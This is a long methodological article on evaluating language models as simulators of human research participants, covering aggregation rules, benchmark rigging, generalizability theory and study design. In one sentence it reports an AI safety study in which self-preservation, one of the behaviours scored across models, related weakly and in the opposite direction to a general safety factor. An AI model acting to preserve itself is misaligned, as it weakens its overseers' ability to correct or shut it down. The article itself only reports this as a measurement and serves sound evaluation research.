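The conclusion in the last column does change. People rated headlines from their own political side as more accurate than those from the other side. GPT-5.2 came close to reproducing this gap, Gemma produced a smaller one, and Llama did not reproduce it at all. Llama is a very small model, so its failures are weak evidence about today's strongest models, and GPT-5.2's good results come from a single experiment.

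### Good enough for a pilot?

A common reply is that a model can help researchers choose which experiments to run without passing all these tests. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė accept this for predicting the direction of effects. As in the human data, all 37 models gave managers more positive attitudes and higher engagement than other staff, and 36 produced a positive indirect effect. Hoq and Weninger also consider models suitable for screening hypotheses. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a laptop study in which GPT-3.5's estimates of what people would pay for more storage and memory were 64% to 90% of the human figures. That could be accurate enough to choose which features to test.

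Models don't always get the direction of an effect right, however. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave six models detailed information about real people, including earlier survey answers, and tested whether the models reproduced 16 effects found in those people's decisions. The models reproduced between five and 11 of them. For the sunk cost effect, five of the six models moved in the opposite direction from people, even though the models predicted individual answers with 68% to 72% accuracy.

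Screening also requires a model to show no effect when there is none. Suppose a researcher has 100 hypotheses, 30 of them true, and a model detects 90% of the true ones. If it also shows effects for two in seven of the false ones, the typical rate in the Lithuanian audit, it will flag 27 true hypotheses and 20 false ones. About 57% of the flagged hypotheses would be true, compared with 30% of the original list. That saves work if the researcher then tests the flagged hypotheses on people, but it is a poor basis for publishing any of them.

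Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn that in pilots meant to estimate the size of an effect, the models' uniform answers make the effect look too large, which leads to follow-up studies with too few people. They recommend using a statistical baseline such as the copula for sample-size calculations instead. A researcher without earlier human data to fit the baseline to would still need a small pilot with people.

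## What is lost when many experiments are averaged into one score?

An average hides which experiments a model fails, and the averaging method can determine which model ranks first. In the invented example below, three models are scored on three tasks, where 100 means a perfect match with human responses.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
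| A | 90 | 40 | 40 | 56.7 | 0.33 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50.0 | 0.83 |
| C | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45.0 | 0.33 |

The mean score puts A first. Mean win rate puts B first, because B beats one of its two rivals on task 1 (0.5) and both on the other two tasks (1 and 1), for an average of 0.83. A third rule, pairwise majority, compares two models at a time and ranks the one that does better on more tasks higher. B beats A on two tasks and C on all three, while C beats A on two, so this rule puts B first, C second, and A, the leader by mean score, last.

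The rules disagree because only the mean reflects the size of A's lead on task 1. That lead matters to a researcher whose experiment resembles task 1. If the experiment resembles task 2 or 3, A is the worst choice of the three models, and the mean of 56.7 does not show this.

### Scales and rivals

The mean score depends on the scale of each task. If researchers scored task 1 out of 50 instead of 100, A would get 45 on it and B would get 25, and both means would be 41.7. The other two rules would give the same results as before.

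A model's mean win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison. Without B, C would lead A by 0.67 to 0.33, but with B included they tie. Adding a fourth model that scores 48 on every task puts A ahead of C, by 0.33 to 0.22, although neither model's answers have changed. A win also counts the same whether the lead is tiny or huge.

HELM, a large suite of tests for language models, first used mean win rate because its tasks used measures on different scales (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026, *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*). In 2025, a new HELM leaderboard used the mean score instead, because win rates depend on which other models are included and can change a lot with small differences in scores.

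Some rules that sound different are nearly the same. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, counts a tie as half a win and proves that, with M models,

mean win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1) / (M − 1)

B's ranks in the example are 2, 1 and 1. Their average is 1.33, and the formula again gives 0.83. Ranking models by average rank therefore always gives the same order as mean win rate. The same proof applies to Bradley–Terry scores, which resemble chess ratings. *DashArena* (2026), which compares how well eight models build interactive dashboards, found the same order with Bradley–Terry scores, a close variant of them and average win rates. Because these methods are so similar, their agreement is weak evidence that the mean score would give the same order.

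*VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) compared more distinct rules on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests with 30 entries on its leaderboard. Under every voting rule it reported, the entry with the highest mean score stayed first, and at least six of the top seven stayed in the top seven. The full ranking changed much more. Its Kendall correlation with the ranking by mean score was 0.41 for the Borda count (equivalent to mean win rate when there are no ties) and 0.23 for a rule based on pairwise majorities. The leaderboard's row for human performance rose by up to 13 places when the rule changed.

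### How SimBench's weights hide its worst failures

SimBench's score is an average over questions, so datasets with more questions have more influence. Hu and colleagues limit this by taking at most 500 questions from each dataset for the whole-population set, and they acknowledge that smaller datasets still carry less weight. But the three datasets they name as the worst failures are all small, with 100 questions on Machiavellianism, 45 on conspiracy beliefs and 136 on jokes, a total of 281 out of 7,167.

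The headline score also includes the questions about narrower groups. Those questions all come from five large surveys. The published averages mostly match what you get by averaging all 13,510 questions together, with each question counting equally. The table compares the resulting weights with the weights when each of the 20 datasets counts equally.

| Datasets | Whole-population set | Headline score | Equal weight per dataset |
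|---|---|---|---|
| The three worst failures | 3.9% | 2.1% | 15% |
| The five large surveys | 34.9% | 65.5% | 25% |
| The other 12 | 61.2% | 32.5% | 60% |

Giving each of the two sets half the weight would barely change the headline shares. With either method, about two-thirds of the score comes from five surveys.

Suppose a model scores −20 on the three worst datasets and 40 on everything else. The headline weights give it 38.8, while equal weights give it 31. A reader who saw only the 38.8 would have little reason to suspect that the model does worse than a uniform guess on some topics.

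Weights can also decide which of two models leads. The Qwen2.5 72B chat model beats o4-mini only on the whole-population set. That set has 53% of the weight, so o4-mini has the smaller average distance. Qwen would have the smaller average only if the set had more than 84%.

Equal weighting also has a problem, because small datasets give noisy scores. One SimBench dataset has only 15 moral dilemmas, so with equal weights each would count 33 times as much as a question from a dataset with 500. As a compromise, Rofin and colleagues propose grouping related tasks and giving every group the same weight. This would stop the surveys from dominating, but somebody still has to decide which tasks are related.

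### Equal weights with unequal influence

Tasks with equal weights can still have very different effects on a ranking. Suppose models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points on one task and 2 on another, and the two sets of scores are unrelated. The first task then accounts for 100/(100 + 4), or 96%, of the variance in the average, so the second hardly affects the ranking.

Something similar happened in computer vision, where Brain-Score rates models by averaging their similarity to primate brain activity and to human and monkey behaviour. In *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) found that the behavioural part explained 95% of the variance in the overall score and the neural part explained 33% (the shares overlap). The two best models overall ranked only 71st and 75th on the neural part. Averaging ranks instead of scores produced an order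 that correlated at just 0.47 with the original.

A poorly chosen scale can also make a serious failure look minor. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) averages over families of measures, with equal weight for each family. Each measure gets a score of

1 − |model's value − human value| / B

with negative results set to zero. For ratings on an 11-point scale, B is 10 for both the mean and the standard deviation. But a standard deviation on that scale can't be much above 5. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 and a model gives the same rating every time, the model still scores 0.75 for variety. The benchmark reports separate checks for this kind of collapse, but they don't count towards the headline score.

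Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with human data. One task was to repeat a list of digits, forwards or backwards. On forward lists of nine digits, the models averaged 75% correct and people 33%. On backward lists of three digits, the models averaged 61% and people 96%. Averaging these two results gives 68% for the models and 64% for people, which looks like a close match even though the models differed widely from people on both.

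Splitting the overall score by topic helps only if models behave similarly within each topic. In CogGym they don't, and Wu and colleagues suggest that an experiment's design would be a better guide than its topic. Hou and colleagues tested five traditional groupings, such as working memory and cognitive control, and found that they were not reliably better than random groups of the same size at predicting how a new family of models would perform.

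### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

No rule can remove all these problems by using rankings alone. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this for elections in 1950, and the proof also applies to benchmarks if tasks are the voters and models are the candidates. With at least two tasks and three models, no rule for combining the tasks' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent order, whatever the tasks' rankings are.
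- If every task ranks one model above another, the overall order does too.
- No single task always decides the order regardless of the others.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two, and not on any third model.

Mean win rate violates the last condition, as the example with the fourth model showed. Rofin and colleagues measured how often this happens on GLUE by starting with two randomly chosen systems and adding the others one at a time. Under the Borda count, these additions changed the order of the systems already ranked about eight times on average.

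Pairwise majority breaks the first condition. Suppose one task ranks the models A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. These results form a cycle, so whichever model is ranked first, another model beats it on two tasks.

The mean score isn't subject to the theorem because it uses the sizes of the scores as well as the rankings. But a researcher who averages scores has to assume that ten points mean the same on every task, which is hard to defend when one task uses a squared correlation and another a Wasserstein distance.

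### Cycles and reversals in real results

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looked for these problems in HELM's results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. Here the voters are different measures of the same exam, such as accuracy, running time and output length. On the formal logic exam, GPT-4 beat a Qwen model on accuracy and length, the Qwen model beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length.

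They found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched every set of three measures drawn from six, and a single cycle among any three models was enough to count a subject. This gave them many chances to find one, so the result doesn't mean that most comparisons are cyclic.

They also ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, and then added one more model. In 44 subjects, this reversed the order of at least two of the original 15. In world history, the added model was a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all of them. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude dropped one place on speed and fell below GPT-3.5 overall.

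These results illustrate the logic of combining rankings, but they don't measure how often rankings of human-likeness have the same problems. Accuracy often conflicts with speed and brevity. Gordienko and colleagues found that pairwise majority gave a consistent order in every case they tested with three measures of accuracy, and in 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy plus time and length. The rate for human-likeness could be between these two or lower. The near-zero rank correlation between first moves in games and masked questionnaire answers is a reason to check for cycles, but two tasks aren't enough to show how common cycles are.

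### Training a model to top the leaderboard

The averaging rule also affects how easily a developer can raise a model's rank by training it on a benchmark's own tasks. In the opening example, suppose C's developer trains it on task 1 until it scores 100. Its mean score rises to 63.3, which puts it first. By mean win rate, C only ties with B and would need to improve on a second task to lead alone.

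*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* applies this idea to 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table shows how many tasks the developer of the median model would have to train on to reach first place.

| Rule | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
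| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean win rate is the hardest rule to exploit with a typical model, because beating every rival on a few tasks can't make up for ordinary results on the rest. But a typical model is far from first place, and models already near it pose the greater risk. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on at most five tasks could take 0.98% of models to first place under mean score, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. The last two figures are too uncertain to show whether mean win rate or pairwise majority is safer against strong contenders.

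The calculation assumes that training raises a task's score to 100% and leaves the other tasks unchanged. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that this favours the developer, since real training may bring only partial gains and may lower scores on other tasks.

A perfect score is even less realistic when the target is human behaviour. Targeted training would probably raise scores more on a distribution-level leaderboard than on an individual-level one, as it did for the two models that Huang and colleagues trained. SimBench's questions and human answers are public, so a developer could raise a model's score a lot by training on its five large surveys alone. There is no evidence here that anyone has done so.

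### The case for a single score

The mean score is a sensible default for someone who has to choose a model before knowing the exact task, if the benchmark's tasks resemble the work to come and a point is worth about the same on each. It then estimates how well the model will do on average. Most people also won't read 20 separate rankings, and Gordienko and colleagues cite evidence that leaderboard rank is correlated with commercial adoption. If a benchmark's makers don't publish an overall score, readers may make up a worse one.

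A single score would be more than a convenience if one underlying strength ran through most tasks. The correlations between tasks show whether that is plausible. Suppose every pair of tasks has the same correlation, r, across models. After putting the tasks on a common scale, the average of k tasks has a correlation with a new task of

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

As the number of tasks grows, the correlation between models' average scores and their scores on a new task approaches √r, where r is the typical correlation between tasks. Adding tasks can't raise it above √r, so r limits how well an overall score can predict the next experiment.

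On BehaviorBench, the distribution-level rankings correlate at about 0.24 on average, so the correlation between an overall score and the ranking on a new task is limited to roughly 0.49, however many tasks are averaged. With the nine existing tasks, the formula gives 0.42. An overall score therefore gives some help in choosing a model for a new experiment, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The measures that Ahlert and colleagues studied correlated at 0.198 on average, for a limit of 0.44. For the limit to reach 0.8, the tasks would have to correlate at 0.64.

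Besides a high average correlation, nearly all the correlations should be positive, and a single component should explain much more of the variance than any component would in random data. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found this pattern in a different field, AI safety. It scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, such as avoiding deception. Of the correlations, 95.3% were positive, with an average of 0.54. One component explained 60.2% of the variance, and it was the only one to exceed what random data would produce. But self-preservation was weakly related to this component in the opposite direction, so an overall score would be a poor guide to that behaviour.

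The correlations also have to be between scores for human-likeness. In CogBattery, the models' performance scores shared two dimensions, and the first was closely tied to model size, yet larger models weren't consistently closer to people. Shared strength in task performance therefore doesn't justify a single score for human-likeness. It would also help to check that the correlations hold among models of similar size and general ability, since including very weak models could produce positive correlations simply because those models fail at everything.

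Even without a shared strength, the rankings can have a structure that guarantees a consistent order under pairwise majority. Gordienko and colleagues describe three such structures:

- Any two tasks disagree about at most one pair of models.
- Any set of models contains a group that each task ranks either entirely above or entirely below the rest (this requires an odd number of tasks).
- The models can be placed along a line so that each task has one favourite point, and models rank lower the further they are from it in either direction (this also requires an odd number of tasks).

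The last structure could plausibly arise in comparisons with people. If models differed only in how varied their answers were, some measures would favour the most uniform models and others would favour models closer to the human amount of variety. Comparing models in pairs by a majority of measures would then give a consistent order, even though the measures had different favourites. But models also differ in bias, so ranking them by variety alone may not be enough.

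These structures guarantee a consistent order, but one can exist without them. If none of them holds, Gordienko and colleagues advise checking the majorities directly, then looking for a model that beats every other, which can exist even when the full order contains a cycle. If there is no such model, they recommend a shortlist, the smallest group in which every member beats every model outside it. They tested this on 80 datasets from the OpenML collection, comparing seven older machine-learning methods on accuracy and two measures of computing time. Only four datasets had one of the structures, but 40 gave a consistent order, and in another 21 one method beat all the others. Of the remaining 19, 18 gave a shortlist shorter than the full list.

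## How many experiments does it take to say that one model is closer to people?

If the lead is small, it usually takes dozens of experiments. The number depends mostly on how much the gap between the two models varies from one experiment to the next, so adding questions to the same few experiments barely helps. A common mistake is to test models on a handful of tasks, calculate the uncertainty for those tasks alone, and then call the winner closer to people in general.

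### The same mistake with words and videos

Psychologists have discussed this mistake since the 1960s. Suppose people in an experiment read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. Testing thousands more people would give very precise reading times for those 40 words, but it wouldn't show that people read nouns faster in general, because the 20 nouns might happen to be easy ones. Coleman raised the problem in 1964, and Herb Clark made it famous in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", according to the blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*.

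A fixed effect is a factor that researchers must keep the same in a repeat study to address the same question. A random effect is a factor whose values are only a sample, so a repeat study could use different ones. Clark complained that researchers treated their words as fixed and then drew conclusions about language in general. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation among people or among words, but not both, found nonexistent effects at least ten times as often as they should have.

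Yarkoni (2020), in *The generalizability crisis*, extends the argument to everything researchers keep constant but mean to generalize over, including the task. In one example, a replication study with more than 2,000 participants at 31 sites, people who had described a criminal's face in words were later worse at recognizing it than people who had listed countries and capitals. But every site used the same video and set of faces. The variance in the effect between videos can't be estimated from a single video, so Yarkoni tried assumed values for it. A value of 0.05, less than the variance of 0.075 between sites, was enough to make an effect of zero plausible.

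A benchmark with thousands of questions from a few tasks has the same weakness. It measures the gap on those tasks precisely but gives little information about other tasks.

### Five tasks or fifty

Suppose two models answer the same items, and each item gets a score for closeness to people. For item i of task t, the difference between the two models' scores is

dₜᵢ = δ + gₜ + eₜᵢ

Here δ is the average gap over all tasks of this kind, gₜ is the extra gap particular to task t, and eₜᵢ is the noise of a single item. The task gaps have a standard deviation of τ (tau) and the item noise has a standard deviation of σ (sigma). With T tasks and n items per task, the standard error of the average gap is given by

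SE² = τ²/T + σ²/(Tn)

The number of items appears only in the second term, so researchers can make that term as small as they like by adding items to each task. The first term shrinks only with more tasks.

In the following invented example, one model leads by 0.03, τ is 0.10 and σ is 0.30. Every design uses 2,500 items.

| Design | Standard error | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks of 500 items | 0.045 | −0.06 to 0.12 |
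| 50 tasks of 50 items | 0.015 | 0.00 to 0.06 |
| Either design, ignoring task spread | 0.006 | 0.02 to 0.04 |

With five tasks, the true standard error is larger than the lead, and even with 50 tasks the result is borderline. The lead looks certain in the last row, where it is five times its standard error.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of tasks needed for the lead to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance:

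T = (1.96 / lead)² × (τ² + σ²/n)

If one model's measured lead is exactly 0.03, it takes 51 tasks of 50 items each to say that the model is closer to people. Even with unlimited items per task, it takes 43. An 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.03 requires 103 tasks of 50 items, because 2.8 replaces 1.96 in the calculation. A lead of 0.06 would need only a quarter as many tasks.

A lead is also of limited use for choosing a model. Given the same numbers, and assuming the task gaps follow a bell curve, the model that is closer to people on average is further from them on about 38% of tasks.

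### Estimating the spread from the results

Researchers can estimate τ from how much the gap varies between tasks, so they don't have to know it in advance. Suppose the gaps on the five invented tasks were 0.15, −0.06, 0.08, −0.09 and 0.07. Their average is 0.03 and their standard deviation is 0.101. Dividing the standard deviation by √5 gives the standard error of 0.045 directly. The variance of the gaps is 0.01025, of which item noise (σ²/n) accounts for only 0.00018, so τ is about 0.10.

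Five gaps are too few to estimate their standard deviation well, and its 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.29. Allowing for this uncertainty widens the interval for the lead to between −0.10 and 0.16.

CogGym publishes a standard error for each model but not for the gap between two models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 0.06 over GLM 5.2 on text, the error of the gap depends on r, the correlation between the two models' scores across the 91 experiments. With a standard error of 0.03 for each model, it is

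0.03 × √(2(1 − r))

The standard error of Gemini's lead is 0.042 if the scores are uncorrelated, 0.030 if r is 0.5 and 0.019 if r is 0.8. The lead could therefore be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.2 standard errors, which ranges from weak to strong evidence. Calculating the standard error from the 91 gaps would show how strong the evidence is.

### Generalizability theory

In real comparisons, scores vary not only with tasks and items but also with prompts, settings and, when a language model grades the answers, the choice of judge. Generalizability theory is a method for measuring all these sources of variation together. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book, and it became a standard tool in educational testing, where a student's mark depends partly on which questions the student got and who marked the answers.

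Researchers first run a pilot that covers every combination of model, task, prompt and judge, and estimate how much of the variance comes from each source and each combination of sources. They then put those variances into a formula like the one above to predict the error of any other design. This lets them compare the benefits of adding 100 items, ten tasks or two judges before paying for any of them.

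Some sources of variation cancel out when we compare models. A task that is equally hard for every model lowers all the scores by the same amount, so the gaps between them don't change. The interaction between model and task, meaning the extent to which a task favours one model over another, does not cancel out. In the formula for two models, τ² is twice the variance of this interaction.

### What more items could not fix

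Two 2026 studies apply the theory to language-model evaluation. Both concentrate on benchmarks in which one language model judges the answers of others.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models give unsafe answers. Three judges rated 141 answers from four models, using five wordings of the judging prompt and eight repetitions. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and differences in how judges reacted to the prompt wordings accounted for another 12.4%. Adding items would reduce neither, so at least 56% of the variance would remain. Differences between items within the same hazard category accounted for 20.8%. Compared with one judge and one prompt, using three of each cut the standard error by 49% but required nine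 times as many ratings. The full design required 120 times as many and cut the error by only another 5%.

The variance was split very differently for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams scored with an answer key rather than a judge. Differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for 2.7%, so adding items was the right first step. Once all 200 available items had been used, spreading further calls over several prompts roughly halved the error compared with making no more calls.

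Messing also showed that more data can make an interval less reliable. Using 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, Messing compared one judge and prompt with the average of three judges and five prompts. A 95% interval calculated from one judge and prompt should contain that average 95% of the time. Its coverage was reasonable with 100 pairs but fell to 78% with 2,000, because the interval had narrowed around a value specific to that judge and prompt.

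The same problem affects a published leaderboard, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on 89 computer tasks. Its intervals reflect only variation between repeated runs of those tasks, and they clearly separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for variation between tasks and between the programs that run the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

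Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asks how well judges can tell systems apart. The study covers about 350,000 judgments. On three public item sets, nine judges scored 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) from 0 to 5, three times per answer. One of its measures is reliability, the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from consistent differences between systems:

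reliability = σₛ² / (σₛ² + error variance)

Here σₛ² is the variance between systems. With one judge and unlimited items, the error variance shrinks to σₛⱼ², which measures how much judges differ in which systems they favour. Adding items therefore cannot raise one judge's reliability above σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₛⱼ²). A common target for reliability is 0.8.

| Item set | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 | Ceiling, all nine judges | Judges needed for 0.8 |
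|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 5 | 0.600 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 3 | 0.706 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 1 | 0.792 | 2 |
| Anand's own set | 0.929 | 1 | 0.746 | 2 |

The numbers of judges are for 30 items. The three extra judges were a deliberately weak model, an old model and a duplicate of one of the six, so the first two columns of figures are the better guide to current practice. Those figures are much less alarming, but a single judge still can't reach 0.8 on MT-Bench under this scoring method.

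The method matters even more. When Anand asked judges which of two answers was better instead of asking for a score, the ceiling rose to 0.986. That part of the study covered only 11 systems, but the lower end of the ceiling's 95% interval was still 0.934. Pairwise comparison also introduced a new problem, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

High reliability doesn't mean the judges are right, either. On a set of human-rated summaries, increasing from one judge and ten items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but the rank correlation with experts' ratings rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

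### From judges to tasks

These variance shares don't apply to comparisons with people, most of which need no judge because the model's answer is a number or one of a few options. But the same algebra works with tasks in place of judges. If different tasks favour different models, adding items to a one-task benchmark can make its comparison of models more reliable only up to a limit.

BehaviorBench gives a rough idea of how low that ceiling might be. Its distribution-level rankings correlate at about 0.24 between tasks on average, which is roughly the reliability of a ranking based on one task. If r is the average correlation between tasks, an average over k tasks has a reliability of

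kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For nine tasks, this gives a reliability of 0.74, which means that if researchers replaced the nine tasks with nine similar ones, the old and new overall rankings would correlate at about that level. Reaching 0.8 would take 13 tasks, and reaching 0.9 would take 29. These estimates are rough because the correlations come from only a few models. If the true average correlation were 0.15, a reliability of 0.8 would take 23 tasks, and if it were 0.35, it would take eight.

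An overall ranking can be fairly stable and still be a poor guide to the next experiment, because averaging evens out the differences between tasks, while the result of a single new experiment still depends on its particular task.

The reliability figures also describe the whole ranking, but neighbours near the top are much harder to separate. In Anand's data, adjacent systems in the true top ten differed by only 0.010 to 0.013 points on average. With one judge, the chance of putting such a pair in the wrong order was 45% to 49%, and using three judges hardly reduced it.

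*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) comes closer to a comparison with people. Hardy and Kim had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, using several prompts. They compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils had learned, and used generalizability theory to find the sources of the errors. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variance in the errors. Most of the rest came from the lessons and the aspects of teaching, and the models tended to have these errors in common. Because the ratings were compared with pupils' progress rather than people's answers, the 15% may not apply to other comparisons. But if models share most of their errors in those too, a ranking reflects only a small part of how far the models are from people.

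Nobody appears to have published a study that crosses many models with many human experiments, several prompts and many items, then reports the variance due to each. Such a study would answer the question directly.

### Published experiments are not a random sample

The formula treats tasks as a random sample, but benchmark makers choose experiments that are available, easy to convert and often well known. Critics of Clark raised a similar objection. According to lecture slides by Schuurman (2011), they argued that researchers often match words carefully between conditions instead of picking them at random, which greatly reduces the bias Clark described.

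Model comparisons already have a strong form of matching, since both models get exactly the same tasks. This removes only the difficulty that the models share. A task can still favour one of them, and τ measures how much this varies between tasks.

The objection does limit what the standard error means. The standard error describes how the result might change with other experiments chosen in the same way, and is probably too small for experiments of a different kind. It also can't reveal a bias common to all the published experiments. If one model gained 0.02 because its training data described those experiments, a thousand more published experiments would show the same false advantage. Messing makes the same point about safety tests, where a benchmark for toxic language that leaves out coded hate speech gives precise but incomplete results.

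Treating tasks as fixed is sometimes correct. A company that will use a model on the same five questionnaires every month only needs to know which model does better on those five. In the invented example, 0.006 is then the right standard error, and the lead is real. But that standard error can't support a claim about other tasks.

Researchers can't estimate τ from a single task, but they can try out assumed values, as Yarkoni did. A lead of 0.03 on one task of 2,500 items stops being significant once τ exceeds 0.014. So the claim that the leader is closer to people in general would depend on the gap hardly changing between tasks.

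Related experiments also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. CogGym's 258 experiments come from 100 papers, or about 2.6 per paper. If the gaps in experiments from the same paper correlated at 0.3 (an invented figure), the 258 would provide about as much information as 175 independent experiments. The correlation may be lower, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's fit can differ greatly between experiments from one paper.

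### Few models, and related ones

Estimates of reliability also depend on the number of models, because they require the variance between models. Even with 42 systems, Anand found that the 95% interval for this variance was wider than the estimate. Anand could estimate the main measure, the smallest difference that the benchmark could detect, to within about 7%, because it depends only on the error variance. For a comparison of five or six models, the standard error of each difference between models is therefore more useful than a reliability coefficient.

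Another problem is that models from the same maker resemble each other. With five open models as judges, Anand found 2.17 times as much disagreement between model families as within them, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale. Models from different makers aren't fully independent either. In Hardy and Kim's study, the models' ratings correlated more strongly with one another than with human experts' ratings.

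Counting different versions of a model as separate systems can also make a benchmark look better at telling models apart than it is. In Anand's main analysis, each model appeared with three prompt configurations, and the configurations accounted for 55.7% of the variance between systems on MT-Bench. When the unit being measured was the model instead, the nine-judge ceiling fell from 0.600 to 0.404.

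Comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Claude Opus 5 requires a good sample of tasks but not of models, because the conclusion is only about those two. The claim that proprietary models are closer to people than open ones requires a good sample of models as well. BehaviorBench includes nine general-purpose proprietary models, but they come from only three companies.

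## What should a comparison of models hold fixed, vary and report?

A good comparison gives people and every model the same tasks and instructions, varies the tasks and prompts according to a plan written in advance, and reports a result for each type of task. Suppose a lab that studies moral judgement and risky choice wants a language model to help it pilot experiments. Its candidates are two proprietary models, A and B, and two open models, C and D.

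### A measure that fits the use

The lab will use the model to decide which experiments are worth running with people, but the evidence will still come from people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this "simulate-then-validate" in *This human study did not involve human subjects*.

For this use, the lab mainly needs to know which versions of a story people will judge more harshly and which gambles they will accept more often. Its main measure is therefore the correlation between the model's mean answers and people's. The lab doesn't square the correlation, because squaring removes the minus sign that shows when a model gets the order backwards. Since a model can exaggerate the differences between people's answers and still correlate highly with them, the lab also reports the average error in points.

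A pilot also has to show when a change makes no difference. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. The lab therefore includes some pairs of stories that differ only in a detail people ignore, and counts how often each model responds differently to the two stories.

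A good ranking won't be enough if the lab later wants to publish simulated answers as evidence. In one simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but a regression estimate based on its labels was off by about 30%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the model's errors are related to the variables in the regression.

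Statistical calibration deals with this by measuring the model's error on a sample of human answers and correcting for it. Suppose a model predicts that people will accept 70% of 1,000 gambles. People also judge a random 100 of them, and on those the model's figure is 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 62%. A worse model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, so the choice of model mostly affects how many people the lab has to recruit.

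### Drawing tasks from a map

*Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers usually design experiments one at a time and leave many details undocumented, so when two results conflict, nobody can tell which difference between the experiments caused the conflict. The paper proposes integrative experiment design, in which researchers first list the features that could vary between experiments. Each combination of features is one possible experiment, and researchers draw their experiments from the whole set.

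The Moral Machine drew its self-driving-car dilemmas from more than 9 million combinations of nine features, and a study of risky choice collected people's decisions on over 10,000 pairs of gambles. The risky-choice study found that people's tendencies to weigh losses more heavily than gains and to overweight small probabilities varied across the gambles, so testing a model on a few gambles of one kind would show only how well it matches people on that kind.

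The lab chooses four types of task:

- dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others
- judgements of blame
- gambles with only gains
- gambles with possible losses

For each type, the lab lists eight features with two settings each, such as whether the harm was intended or whether one option is certain. That gives 256 combinations. The lab draws 20 at random and turns each into a short experiment with ten items. It uses five of the 20 to try out prompts and keeps the other 15 for the test, which makes 60 test tasks across all types.

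Random sampling protects against some of the effects of memorization. Hullman and colleagues explain that if researchers define the full set of scenarios, sample from it at random and hold some out, the estimate of a model's accuracy is valid for that set, even if the model has memorized part of it. But the lab's future pilots will use new stories, where memorization won't help. In a review that Hullman and colleagues cite, only one of 53 studies tested models on new scenarios.

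The lab therefore writes its own stories and gambles and collects new human answers. It also runs ten famous experiments to see how much better each model does on familiar material, but doesn't count them towards the main score.

In a published commentary, Dubova, Sloman and colleagues object that integrative design risks being "prematurely exploitative", because researchers may settle on a map before they know which experiments best capture what they are studying. If the lab's eight features leave out something important, all 60 tasks could leave it out too. Almaatouq and colleagues reply that the map can change, and that two experiments with the same features but different results reveal a missing feature. The lab can look for missing features by writing two quite different stories for a few of the feature combinations.

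### The same test for people and models

As in CogGym, one file generates both the web page for people and the prompt for models. Each of 1,000 people completes four tasks in random order, so each item gets 50 human answers.

The main score uses repeated individual answers, because all four models can provide them. As a check, the lab asks every model to state percentages. It doesn't use token probabilities for C and D alone, since that would make it hard to separate the effect of the method from the differences between the models.

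Conde and colleagues recommend sending each item to the model in a new request, because earlier questions and answers can influence later ones. For researchers who want to send a whole list at once, they suggest sending it in two different orders. If the two sets of ratings correlate below 0.96, the answers probably depend on one another. Human participants can't forget the previous item, but showing them the items in random order spreads its influence evenly.

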